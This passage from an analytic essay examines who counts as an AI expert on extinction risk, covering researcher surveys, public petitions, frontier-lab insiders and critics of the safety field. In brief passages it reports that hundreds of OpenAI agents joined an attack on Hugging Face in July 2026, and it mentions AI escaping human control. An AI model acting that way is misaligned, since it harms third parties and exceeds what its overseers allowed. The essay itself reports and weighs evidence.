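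This rules out the explanation that the 2023 median resulted from safety specialists and their sympathisers answering in large numbers, because the median would have been the same without them. But the people who replied may still think differently from those who did not. Suppose two researchers have both thought "very little" about the subject. One who has a vague feeling that AI is dangerous may be more willing to answer questions about its future than one who thinks all such forecasts are a waste of time, so the survey may include only the first.

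The reply also applies only to the median. If the 10.3% with a particular interest had given an average risk estimate of 50%, for instance, they would have contributed about five percentage points to a mean of 16.2%. A newspaper that reports the mean therefore can't rely on this check.

Another difficulty with counting AI authors as experts on the risk is that some of those surveyed had hardly thought about it. The answer "very little" came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". People who chose it helped to show that the sample wasn't full of activists, but their answers can hardly be informed judgements about extinction. Perhaps the risk looks much the same to a newcomer as to someone who has read about it for years, or perhaps people simply say 5% when a stranger asks them about an unlikely disaster. AI Impacts itself notes that respondents who aren't used to probabilities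 may say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%.

The team also looked up details about many people who did not reply. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, so a more balanced sample might have produced a slightly higher estimate. The team can use such checks to correct for gender or education, which it can find in public records, but it can't look up what the roughly 17,000 researchers who did not reply think about catastrophe.

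### From "AI authors" to "experts"

Grace and colleagues call the respondents to their 2023 survey "AI authors" in the paper's title and "researchers who had published" at leading venues in its summary. They say plainly that these people are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. But the survey is called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and in the paper they sometimes call respondents "experts" without saying what they are experts in.

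One participant in a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* doubted that everyone in such a broad group was an expert, let alone one with relevant expertise. Another replied that the survey was aimed at machine learning researchers, and that "expert" was never meant to imply special knowledge of risk. That is a fair account of the paper. But someone who reads in a headline that experts see a chance of extinction will naturally take them for experts on extinction, even if no one has said anything false.

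Some news outlets misreported the survey's 5% figure. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed to more than 1,500 researchers the claim that there is a 5% chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. The researchers had not agreed on a number, and the question also covered outcomes other than extinction. IFLScience called 5% the "mean" prediction, but it was the median, and the mean was more than three times as high. TIME (2024) reported more accurately that a majority of respondents put the chance at 5% or more. A careless reader could also take the median to mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction, which the survey doesn't support.

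Portfolio's report on the 2024 survey shows how hard it is, even for a careful journalist, to describe the results accurately. The report explains that the question covered more than extinction and that the sample doesn't represent all AI experts or the whole industry. But it also says that half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more, when the figure describes only the people who replied, about a tenth of those invited.

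Old figures also stay in use. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the general question and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023. The 10% in its title matches the researchers' newer median, but a reader who sees only this comparison would conclude that the models are more worried than AI researchers. According to the paper, the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts, so the survey may have influenced the models too.

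Other surveys use "published researcher" more loosely. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews. The 103 respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, which don't need to pass peer review. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. The poll is newer than AI Impacts' evidence, but it covers a much smaller and more broadly defined group, and the answers don't give a risk estimate.

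### Why frontier companies are under-represented

The publication rule also leaves out many people who build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 survey think researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues.

Research suggests that career moves add to the problem. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that researchers who move from universities to industry publish less and patent more. Pay helps explain why they move. The best-paid 1% of industry scientists who still publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics.

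*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, which used data on 150,000 computer science researchers, also found that those who joined top technology firms went on to publish fewer papers. Among similar authors who submitted to a leading AI conference, having a paper accepted raised the probability of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. So a paper that qualifies someone as an AI author also makes them slightly more likely to take a job where they will publish less.

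AI Impacts invites people to its surveys based on a recent paper, so they can quickly stop qualifying. Someone who published in 2022 and then joined a company to work on unreleased models could have received an invitation in 2023. Unless they published again that year, they would not have qualified for the 2024 survey, although they probably knew more about advanced AI by then.

It is harder to say how much this changes the median. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. If frontier researchers also think catastrophe more likely, leaving them out lowers the survey's median. But a person can expect very rapid progress and still think it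 will end well, and 25 interviews are too few to measure the difference. AI Impacts found in 2023 that the median was at least 5% among both industry and university respondents, though "industry" includes many companies that don't develop frontier AI.

The gap may matter more in future. Of the 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. People elsewhere who publish AI research would then be judging the danger of systems they had never worked with. A survey could invite company researchers whether or not they publish, but there is no public list of them for outsiders to check, and the organiser would again have to decide whom to ask.

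## The case for counting prominent signatories and company insiders

A signatory is anyone who signs a public statement on AI risk, which company researchers can do even if they publish nothing. An insider is a current or former employee of a company that develops frontier AI. The argument for treating these people as experts begins with accountability. A survey respondent can give a risk estimate of 10% and forget about it, but a signatory's colleagues, employer and critics can see who signed, so a foolish warning may damage the signatory's reputation. Some signatories also helped invent the methods behind today's AI systems, and some insiders have worked with systems that nobody outside their company has used.

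### Famous people from other fields

A reputation can also lend weight to claims about subjects its owner doesn't know well. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied the warnings about AI that prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs gave between 2014 and 2018. Galanos calls them "expanding experts" because their expertise in other fields is undeniable but their knowledge of AI is questionable. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming.

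Galanos traced the famous commentators' influence by putting the events of those years in order, following their statements through the press, and looking for effects in policy documents from the EU, Britain and the United States. Experts on AI were largely absent from the debate. This kind of evidence can show that officials took up an idea after famous people voiced it, but not easily what the officials would have written if Hawking hadn't commented on AI, and it has no bearing on whether he was right.

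Galanos recommended that governments bring AI experts into policymaking, but the meaning of "AI expert" was changing. Specialists in neural networks had long avoided the label "AI", partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations, while researchers in the older, symbolic tradition dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. When neural networks succeeded, their specialists reclaimed the label. Galanos describes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as influential in this change, and Hinton has since become one of the best-known people to warn of human extinction from AI.

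Concern about commentators with large audiences continued after 2018. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat scrutinise the technical merits of public claims by influential figures in technology and treat "AI" as a political concept that can mobilise people.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

By 2023 the complaint that AI experts were missing no longer held. That May, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, headed the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that the signatories included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning.

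The signatories all endorsed a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, labeled each signatory as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". It applied the first label fairly strictly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are listed as AI scientists, but Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed as a notable figure, as are the people who were then chief technology officers at OpenAI and Microsoft. Martin Hellman is also listed as a notable figure, even though he won a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work in cryptography.

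The press release was looser. It counted Hellman among the "three Turing Award winners" who had signed but did not mention his field. Its headline began "Top AI Scientists Warn", so a reader who saw only the headline would not have known that the list also included a congressman and a climate campaigner.

The Center verified signatories by email or personal contact. This protects against forged names, but it doesn't test what signatories know about AI or how likely they think extinction is.

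Agreeing that something should be a global priority reveals very little about a person's risk estimate. About eight billion people are alive, so even a one in a thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. Someone who gave that estimate could sign the statement in good conscience, and so could someone who thought extinction more likely than not. The statement also has no date and doesn't mention permanent disempowerment, which a risk estimate includes.

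The signatories' later estimates confirm that a signature on the 2023 list doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The same article gives Amodei's range as 10–25%, but for a "civilizational catastrophe", which many people could survive.

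*Statement on AI Risk* presents the sentence as a way to open up discussion and to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on an effective altruism forum, the organisers said they hoped to bring existential risk from AI further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming eccentric. A list of eminent names is a sensible way to do that, because it shows that respectable people hold the view. It doesn't show how many of their colleagues share it, but the organisers were not running a poll.

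### A petition for the public and one for employees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, published a more demanding text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that such AI could be developed safely.

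Anyone could sign the statement, and it now has more than 71,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, quotes Prince Harry among the supporters. According to plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, about 5,000 signatures came through the campaign group Ekō, a route that seemed to involve less checking.

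The total number of signatures is evidence of a successful campaign, but it is a poor guide to expert opinion and not a very good one to public opinion. The organisers' own poll is better evidence of what the public thinks. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the organisers' position and 5% favoured the status quo.

The demand for scientific consensus also raises again the question of who counts as an expert. The ban might last for decades if only safety specialists had to agree, but it might end much sooner if a majority of all published AI researchers were enough.

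Only people who work at frontier AI companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, so a recruiter at Anthropic was eligible but a university professor was not. A launch-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September the total had passed 1,300, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

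This list partly fills the gap left by surveys of published researchers. It includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, along with many people who train unreleased models. It also includes an account executive, a content producer and at least one recruiter. These employees count as insiders, but they may know no more than a well-read outsider about how a model could escape control.

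The signatories asked for rather little. They want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* instead describes the request as a call for a slowdown. Someone who thinks AI development should continue at full speed for now, but wants a way to slow it later, could have signed the statement and still oppose a slowdown.

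Some signatories also risked little by signing. Amodei signed, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI supported the idea as a company. Staff who publicly agree with their chief executive put their careers at little risk. Even so, 267 of the original signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have worried about future employers or strangers online, but the argument from reputation doesn't apply to them.

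### Signatures without a denominator

Headlines about these statements usually give the number of people who signed but not the number who had the chance to. If 2,000 people had read "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of launch day and were free to sign it, the 1,134 who did would be a majority of 57%. If 20,000 had read it, they would be less than 6%. AI Impacts can at least report how many researchers it invited and how many answered, so critics can argue about those who didn't. The organisers of an open petition can't report how many people considered signing and declined, and petitions in the climate dispute have the same weakness.

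If a petition is limited to a company's employees, it could be possible to calculate what share of them signed, because the company knows how many people it employs. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding the return of Sam Altman, whom the board had just dismissed. Both numbers became public, so outsiders could see that about 90% had signed.

Measuring support for the petition among a company's employees would require deciding which employees to count. Google has well over 100,000, and most have nothing to do with frontier AI. Its 191 signatories are a tiny share of the company but might be a large share of its safety researchers. Choosing which group to use as the denominator means deciding who is an expert, which the petition seemed to make unnecessary.

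A missing name is even harder to interpret. A researcher might not sign because she never saw the statement, fears for her job, finds the wording too weak, or thinks the worry is nonsense. The launch list of "Pacing the Frontier", for example, opens with its best-known names, and Altman's is not among them. Yet the next day he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

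Some people who did not sign in 2023 plainly disagreed. The Living Library quotes Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, who called the fear "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, who called the subject "an absurd use of our time". Their opinions are known from these public statements rather than from their missing signatures. The Center for AI Safety noted that no leaders from Meta had signed, but this does not show that all of them shared LeCun's view.

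### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

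Two Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Nolan notes that Marks was speaking for himself, not the company.

Hubinger's figure is his own, but he also wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, and Marks was describing his colleagues. Both are better placed than outsiders to know what their colleagues think. But they may talk mostly to people who share their worries, as Bensinger's failed prediction about safety researchers suggests. An anonymous staff survey, broken down by seniority, could settle what their colleagues believe.

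Within days the press was publishing lists of experts. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine "AI experts" who warned that AI could kill everyone "very soon". Nearly all worked or had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Zeteo listed them because they had spoken out in the previous 72 hours. One, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes.

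International Business Times chose Hinton, Bengio, Coxon, Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has argued for years that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The five qualify as experts in different ways. Hinton and Bengio helped to create the field, Hubinger is a safety specialist, Yudkowsky writes about the danger but doesn't build frontier systems, and Coxon built such systems without holding a safety post. All five are alarmed, as anyone on a list of experts warning about extinction would be.

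The article acknowledges that the five disagree about the odds, then calls their figures "different numbers on the same claim". But Hinton's 10% is far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That is a grave warning, but losing control of AI is not the same as the human extinction mentioned in the headline.

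Many of the names were familiar from earlier statements. Coxon, Hubinger and Wolfe had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Hinton and Bengio had signed the 2023 statement. Someone who has followed the news since 2023 could easily think the number of signatories keeps growing, when some of them are the same people signing again.

The warnings did not necessarily mean that opinion inside the companies had shifted that week either. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, quotes an Anthropic employee's internal message about Coxon's comments: "It's what we've all been saying." Connor Leahy, who works for a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said researchers had worried that others would think them alarmist. Speaking became easier once a few people had done so. The article does describe a real increase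 in concern, but dates it to July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Palisade's interviews appeared soon after Coxon's resignation. Palisade tells viewers that its sample is unrepresentative and that it broadly agrees with Coxon. According to SMARTmania, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. The people in the ten unpublished interviews could be calmer or more frightened. Only one of the twelve published interviewees, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he had already left. The series is useful as a record of how particular people reason. Neel Nanda, for example, says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Twelve volunteers can't show how common such views are among their colleagues.

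An insider can resign over safety without fearing extinction. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi writes that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left because of the company's safety culture but isn't especially worried about existential risk. Counting him among the experts who fear extinction would misrepresent his view.

### What insiders know

The best argument for listening to insiders is that they have seen things outsiders haven't. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, claimed that these companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are.

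In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, who works at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tried to estimate how useful inside access to a frontier company is. He asked how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much useful information as he would from working at one. He guessed about two and a half months, close to the median guess of the company staff he had asked.

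His examples show that insiders' advantage varies a lot. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and it kept the reasoning methods behind a later model, o1, secret for about ten months. More recently, competition has pushed companies to release models soon after testing them. Employees still know much more than outsiders about how their company trains models to behave well and how its managers react to bad news. But they know little about rival companies and not everything about their own.

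Buck is unusually well connected, so the gap is probably wider for most professors. He was also judging information by whether it helps make AI go well, which isn't quite the same as whether it helps someone estimate the chance of extinction. On the risk itself, some employees told him that what they learned inside had moderately changed their views, while others said it had made little difference. Insiders who had seen something close to proof of a coming catastrophe would probably have changed their views more. Buck expects the advantage to grow if AI starts to speed up its own development, because a company with a clear lead would have less reason to release its best systems.

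Insiders often can't show outsiders what they know. The 2024 letter had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept employees from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained in turn that the signatories had offered few details. Both complaints are reasonable. An employee who isn't allowed to describe the evidence is asking the public to trust her judgement, so her access is much less useful for settling an argument.

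Outside investigators can sometimes get around this. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People who have never worked at OpenAI can now debate what those findings mean.

### Money and the cost of speaking

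Insiders' pay may affect what they say, but the direction isn't obvious. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. That suspicion is more plausible for a chief executive who signs a mild one-sentence statement than for Coxon. Nolan reports that Anthropic was hoping to list its shares as early as mid-October 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Few companies would want their own alignment lead to tell investors, the month before listing, that they have no plan for making superintelligence safe.

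An employee with shares also has a reason to downplay the danger. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, current staff understate their beliefs in public.

Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of her Palisade interview that they should absolutely distrust what she says, because the lab pays her. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. He cannot actually make that trade, so his statement is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation. George Combe was probably sincere about phrenology, so even a resignation shows only that a person believes the warning, not that the warning is correct.

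Staff who aren't alarmed are the hardest to find in this evidence. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios report from November 2026 based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Some researchers at the two companies wanted to halt all training of new models. Others believed that people will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it becomes. A researcher with that much confidence has little reason to sign a warning, resign in protest or volunteer for an interview about extinction.

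## The case against treating safety researchers as neutral experts

Selection helps explain why few unworried researchers appear in petitions and interviews. Some critics make the more serious charge that the AI safety field produces the worry it reports. They argue that safety specialists are not neutral experts because they learned their conclusions from a close-knit community, because those conclusions come from an ideology, or because someone benefits from them. Each argument needs its own evidence, since one can be right even if the others are wrong.

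### How a community spreads its assumptions

Shazeda Ahmed, an AI ethics specialist at UCLA, began studying AI safety in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. They wanted to know how people produce knowledge about something so speculative. In a podcast interview transcribed by Podchaser, she says they started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Their study concludes that overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups had formed around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority.

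Ahmed and colleagues examined four practices that hold this community together. One is recruitment through web forums and career advice. Newcomers have often studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some studied philosophy or physics. They read the forums and then the same few books, such as *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and *The Precipice* by Toby Ord. The study opens with an imaginary student whose reading, career and idea of the danger all come to be shaped by this one community. She joins a reading group, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time reading forum papers about making them safer.

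People who forecast AI's arrival attach a date to the worry. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, is quoted in Transformer as saying that someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers.

Much of the community's research therefore goes onto web forums without peer review, and Ahmed says members build on each other's work very quickly. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a site for such work, people must earn the trust of existing members by posting good material, and the moderators say a job in alignment isn't enough.

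The last of the four practices is the prize competition. A sponsor chooses the problem, so entrants have probably already accepted that it is worth solving.

Most fields recruit, train and reward people in similar ways. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study rival communities in the same depth, so they can't show that safety researchers influence one another more than AI ethicists do. They also started from one fund, which may have led them to people that funder already saw as allies. Describing how newcomers meet an idea doesn't show how many would have reached it anyway.

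People close to the field have made similar complaints. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on an effective altruism forum, raises the concern that newcomers can leave believing the conclusions but confused about the arguments. Transformer, whose main funder also pays for a great deal of AI safety work, describes a bubble in which people may mistake groupthink for truth. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, writes that one reason safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in mainstream venues is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. These admissions carry more weight than a rival's complaint because the people making them want the field to succeed. Peer review might not solve the problem, since overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT, according to Transformer.

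If Ahmed and colleagues are right, agreement among safety specialists is worth less than the number of specialists suggests. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity and their errors are independent. Many of the errors cancel out in the average. Now suppose that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, because they have read the same books and trust the same forecasts. The average is then only about as reliable as the average of five independent people:

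100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8

Nobody has measured this correlation among safety specialists. Their answers to Bensinger's survey ranged from about 2% to 98%, so shared reading hasn't made them agree on a number. But they could still share a mistaken assumption that pushes all their estimates in the same direction.

Ahmed also does boundary-work. In the interview she contrasts the community's "speculative fears" with "real world examples" such as police arresting the wrong person because of faulty face recognition. She points out that people worked on bias in AI for years before "the community that calls itself AI safety" existed. She is claiming the word "safety" for a different group of researchers, a move Gieryn called expansion.

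### The ideology argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the writer Émile Torres look at where the ideas came from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Roughly, the first four are about using technology to remake humanity, and the other three are about how to reason and whom to help.

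In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI grew out of the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to the same bundle of ideologies.

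This history is mainly a criticism of the wish to build AGI, and it bears less directly on the fear of AGI. If people with a careless utopian ideology really are building the most powerful technology in history, that is hardly a reason to worry less about the outcome.

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) criticises the study of existential risk more directly. Grba reads Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk as covering any failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. On this reading, a fair and sustainable society that made no further major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, alongside nuclear war. Grba also notes that Bostrom's essay discusses "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenicist fear that less intelligent people will outbreed more intelligent ones.

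The point about the definition is a good one, even for readers who don't care about the history of transhumanism. Surveys that ask specialists about the loss of humanity's "potential", as one did around 2021, measure their values as well as their forecasts. Grba, citing Cremer and Kemp, adds that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries. Such a group could easily overlook dangers that people elsewhere already live with.

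Grba's objection to the danger itself is weaker. He sees no reason to think that software built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But the instrumental convergence argument is that such a system would seek power only as a means to its goal. Grba describes this correctly when he says that the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry doesn't depend on machines having a will to power.

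Grba spends much of his paper trying to expel existential risk studies from science. He writes of "intellectual charlatanism", reports that other critics call the field pseudoscientific, and suggests that "superintelligence" could usually be replaced by "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. This repeats Tyndall's contrast between science and religion. Yampolskiy would presumably expel Grba in turn, since Grba is an artist and scholar with no obvious training in AI safety.

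Gebru similarly tweeted in 2023 that Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, after he wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Bengio's work on deep learning had not changed, but by applying the label she presented him as a convert rather than an expert with a worrying opinion.

### The interest argument

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces a passage arguing that presenting AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete and investors to spend, weakens the case for regulating the industry, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters by industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around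 who counts as an expert", a description that closely matches Gieryn's concept of boundary-work.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that history suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. On this view, a warning about runaway machines is convenient for a company because it draws attention away from the company itself. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for executives warning that AI could be catastrophic, then saying they must build it quickly before somebody less responsible does. Grba adds that leading companies have suggested licensing only developers with strong internal controls, which would keep out smaller rivals.

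Governments can use the same fears. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that talk of existential risk has increased American anxiety about losing an AI race to China, which makes limits on chip exports look like a safety measure. But the resulting rivalry may raise the risk as much as lower it.

The claim that doomsday talk weakens regulation is harder to accept. Wang also describes SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that aimed to stop certain AI models from causing mass casualties. Fear of extreme risks helped inspire the bill, which would have placed duties on developers. Companies don't always benefit from alarm either. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there faced "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If that is typical, company research makes AI look safer than the researchers think it is.

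Campaigners and non-profit researchers have interests too. Transformer reports that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Funders, researchers and company staff often live near each other, and many are friends or partners. An organisation that exists to reduce a risk would find it awkward to conclude that the risk is tiny. This is a conflict of interest, and the usual remedies are disclosure and checks by people who don't share it. It doesn't show that anyone has distorted a result or that the risk is small.

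Critics who make the interest argument often present the dangers their own field studies as the "real" ones. *Nature*'s editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks", although they could not know that the other risks weren't actual. At the British summit on AI safety in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a deepfake made by an abusive partner is not "existential" for the woman it threatens. Wang quotes her approvingly as asking, in effect, "safety for whom?" The question is fair, but it changes the meaning of "existential", which at the summit had referred to threats to humanity as a whole.

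Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a sociological term for something different groups can use together without agreeing on what it means. This is nearly the opposite of boundary-work, because the vagueness keeps people from being excluded. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is an example of the common ground this can produce. It argues that a flawed, fairly stupid AI system connected to nuclear weapons is more likely to kill millions than a superintelligent one, and that work on present problems can also reduce the long-term danger.

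### Origins and motives

Even if every safety specialist got the worry about AI from the same book, the worry could still be correct. Its origins are also more mixed than the TESCREAL account suggests. Wang quotes a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960, decades before anyone called themselves an effective altruist. Wiener said that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance would come nearer.

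How safety researchers came to their views still matters to a reader who can't judge the arguments and has to rely on what experts believe. For that reader, agreement among a hundred worried specialists is impressive only if they reached their opinions separately. The community's history matters less to a reader who can follow the arguments.

Every side has interests that could bias its judgment. Ethics researchers compete with safety researchers for grants and for seats at summits. *Nature*'s editorial asked for "researchers who study the harms of AI" to be invited to the British summit, a reasonable request that would also benefit many of the people the editors had consulted. Companies that want fewer rules benefit when the public thinks extinction is a fantasy. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, a software company that sells AI to governments, published an attack on "the AI warnings"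 in September 2026. Ahmed, who has worked at the AI Now Institute, is no more neutral than the people she studied.

Having a stake in the issue doesn't prove that someone is insincere, either. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, Ethan Zuckerman uses the term TESCREAL critically, but he treats both the doomers and the people who want to speed AI up as sincere.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

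The philosopher Huw Price thinks *Nature* broke a basic rule of risk management. As Price (2023) puts it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it needs to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home someone who is having one could kill them. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. When one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal.

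Price suggests commercial flying as a very rough standard for acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight. He would treat that as an upper limit for a technology that could destroy the species. A researcher who is 99% sure that AI won't cause extinction may sound like a sceptic, but she still allows a 1% chance, which is about 100,000 times that limit and so far too high to justify dropping the subject by that standard.

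Price says that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss scientists such as Russell, let alone with the certainty required, and that they questioned the scientists' motives instead. He doesn't claim that Russell is right, and he wants governments to deal with present and future dangers together. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature* that October with *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. In Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen, a critic of the "doomsters", agreed with them that the editorial had dismissed the concern without engaging with it.

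His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials said they were "appalled" by the warning, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100, which is 1,000 times higher.

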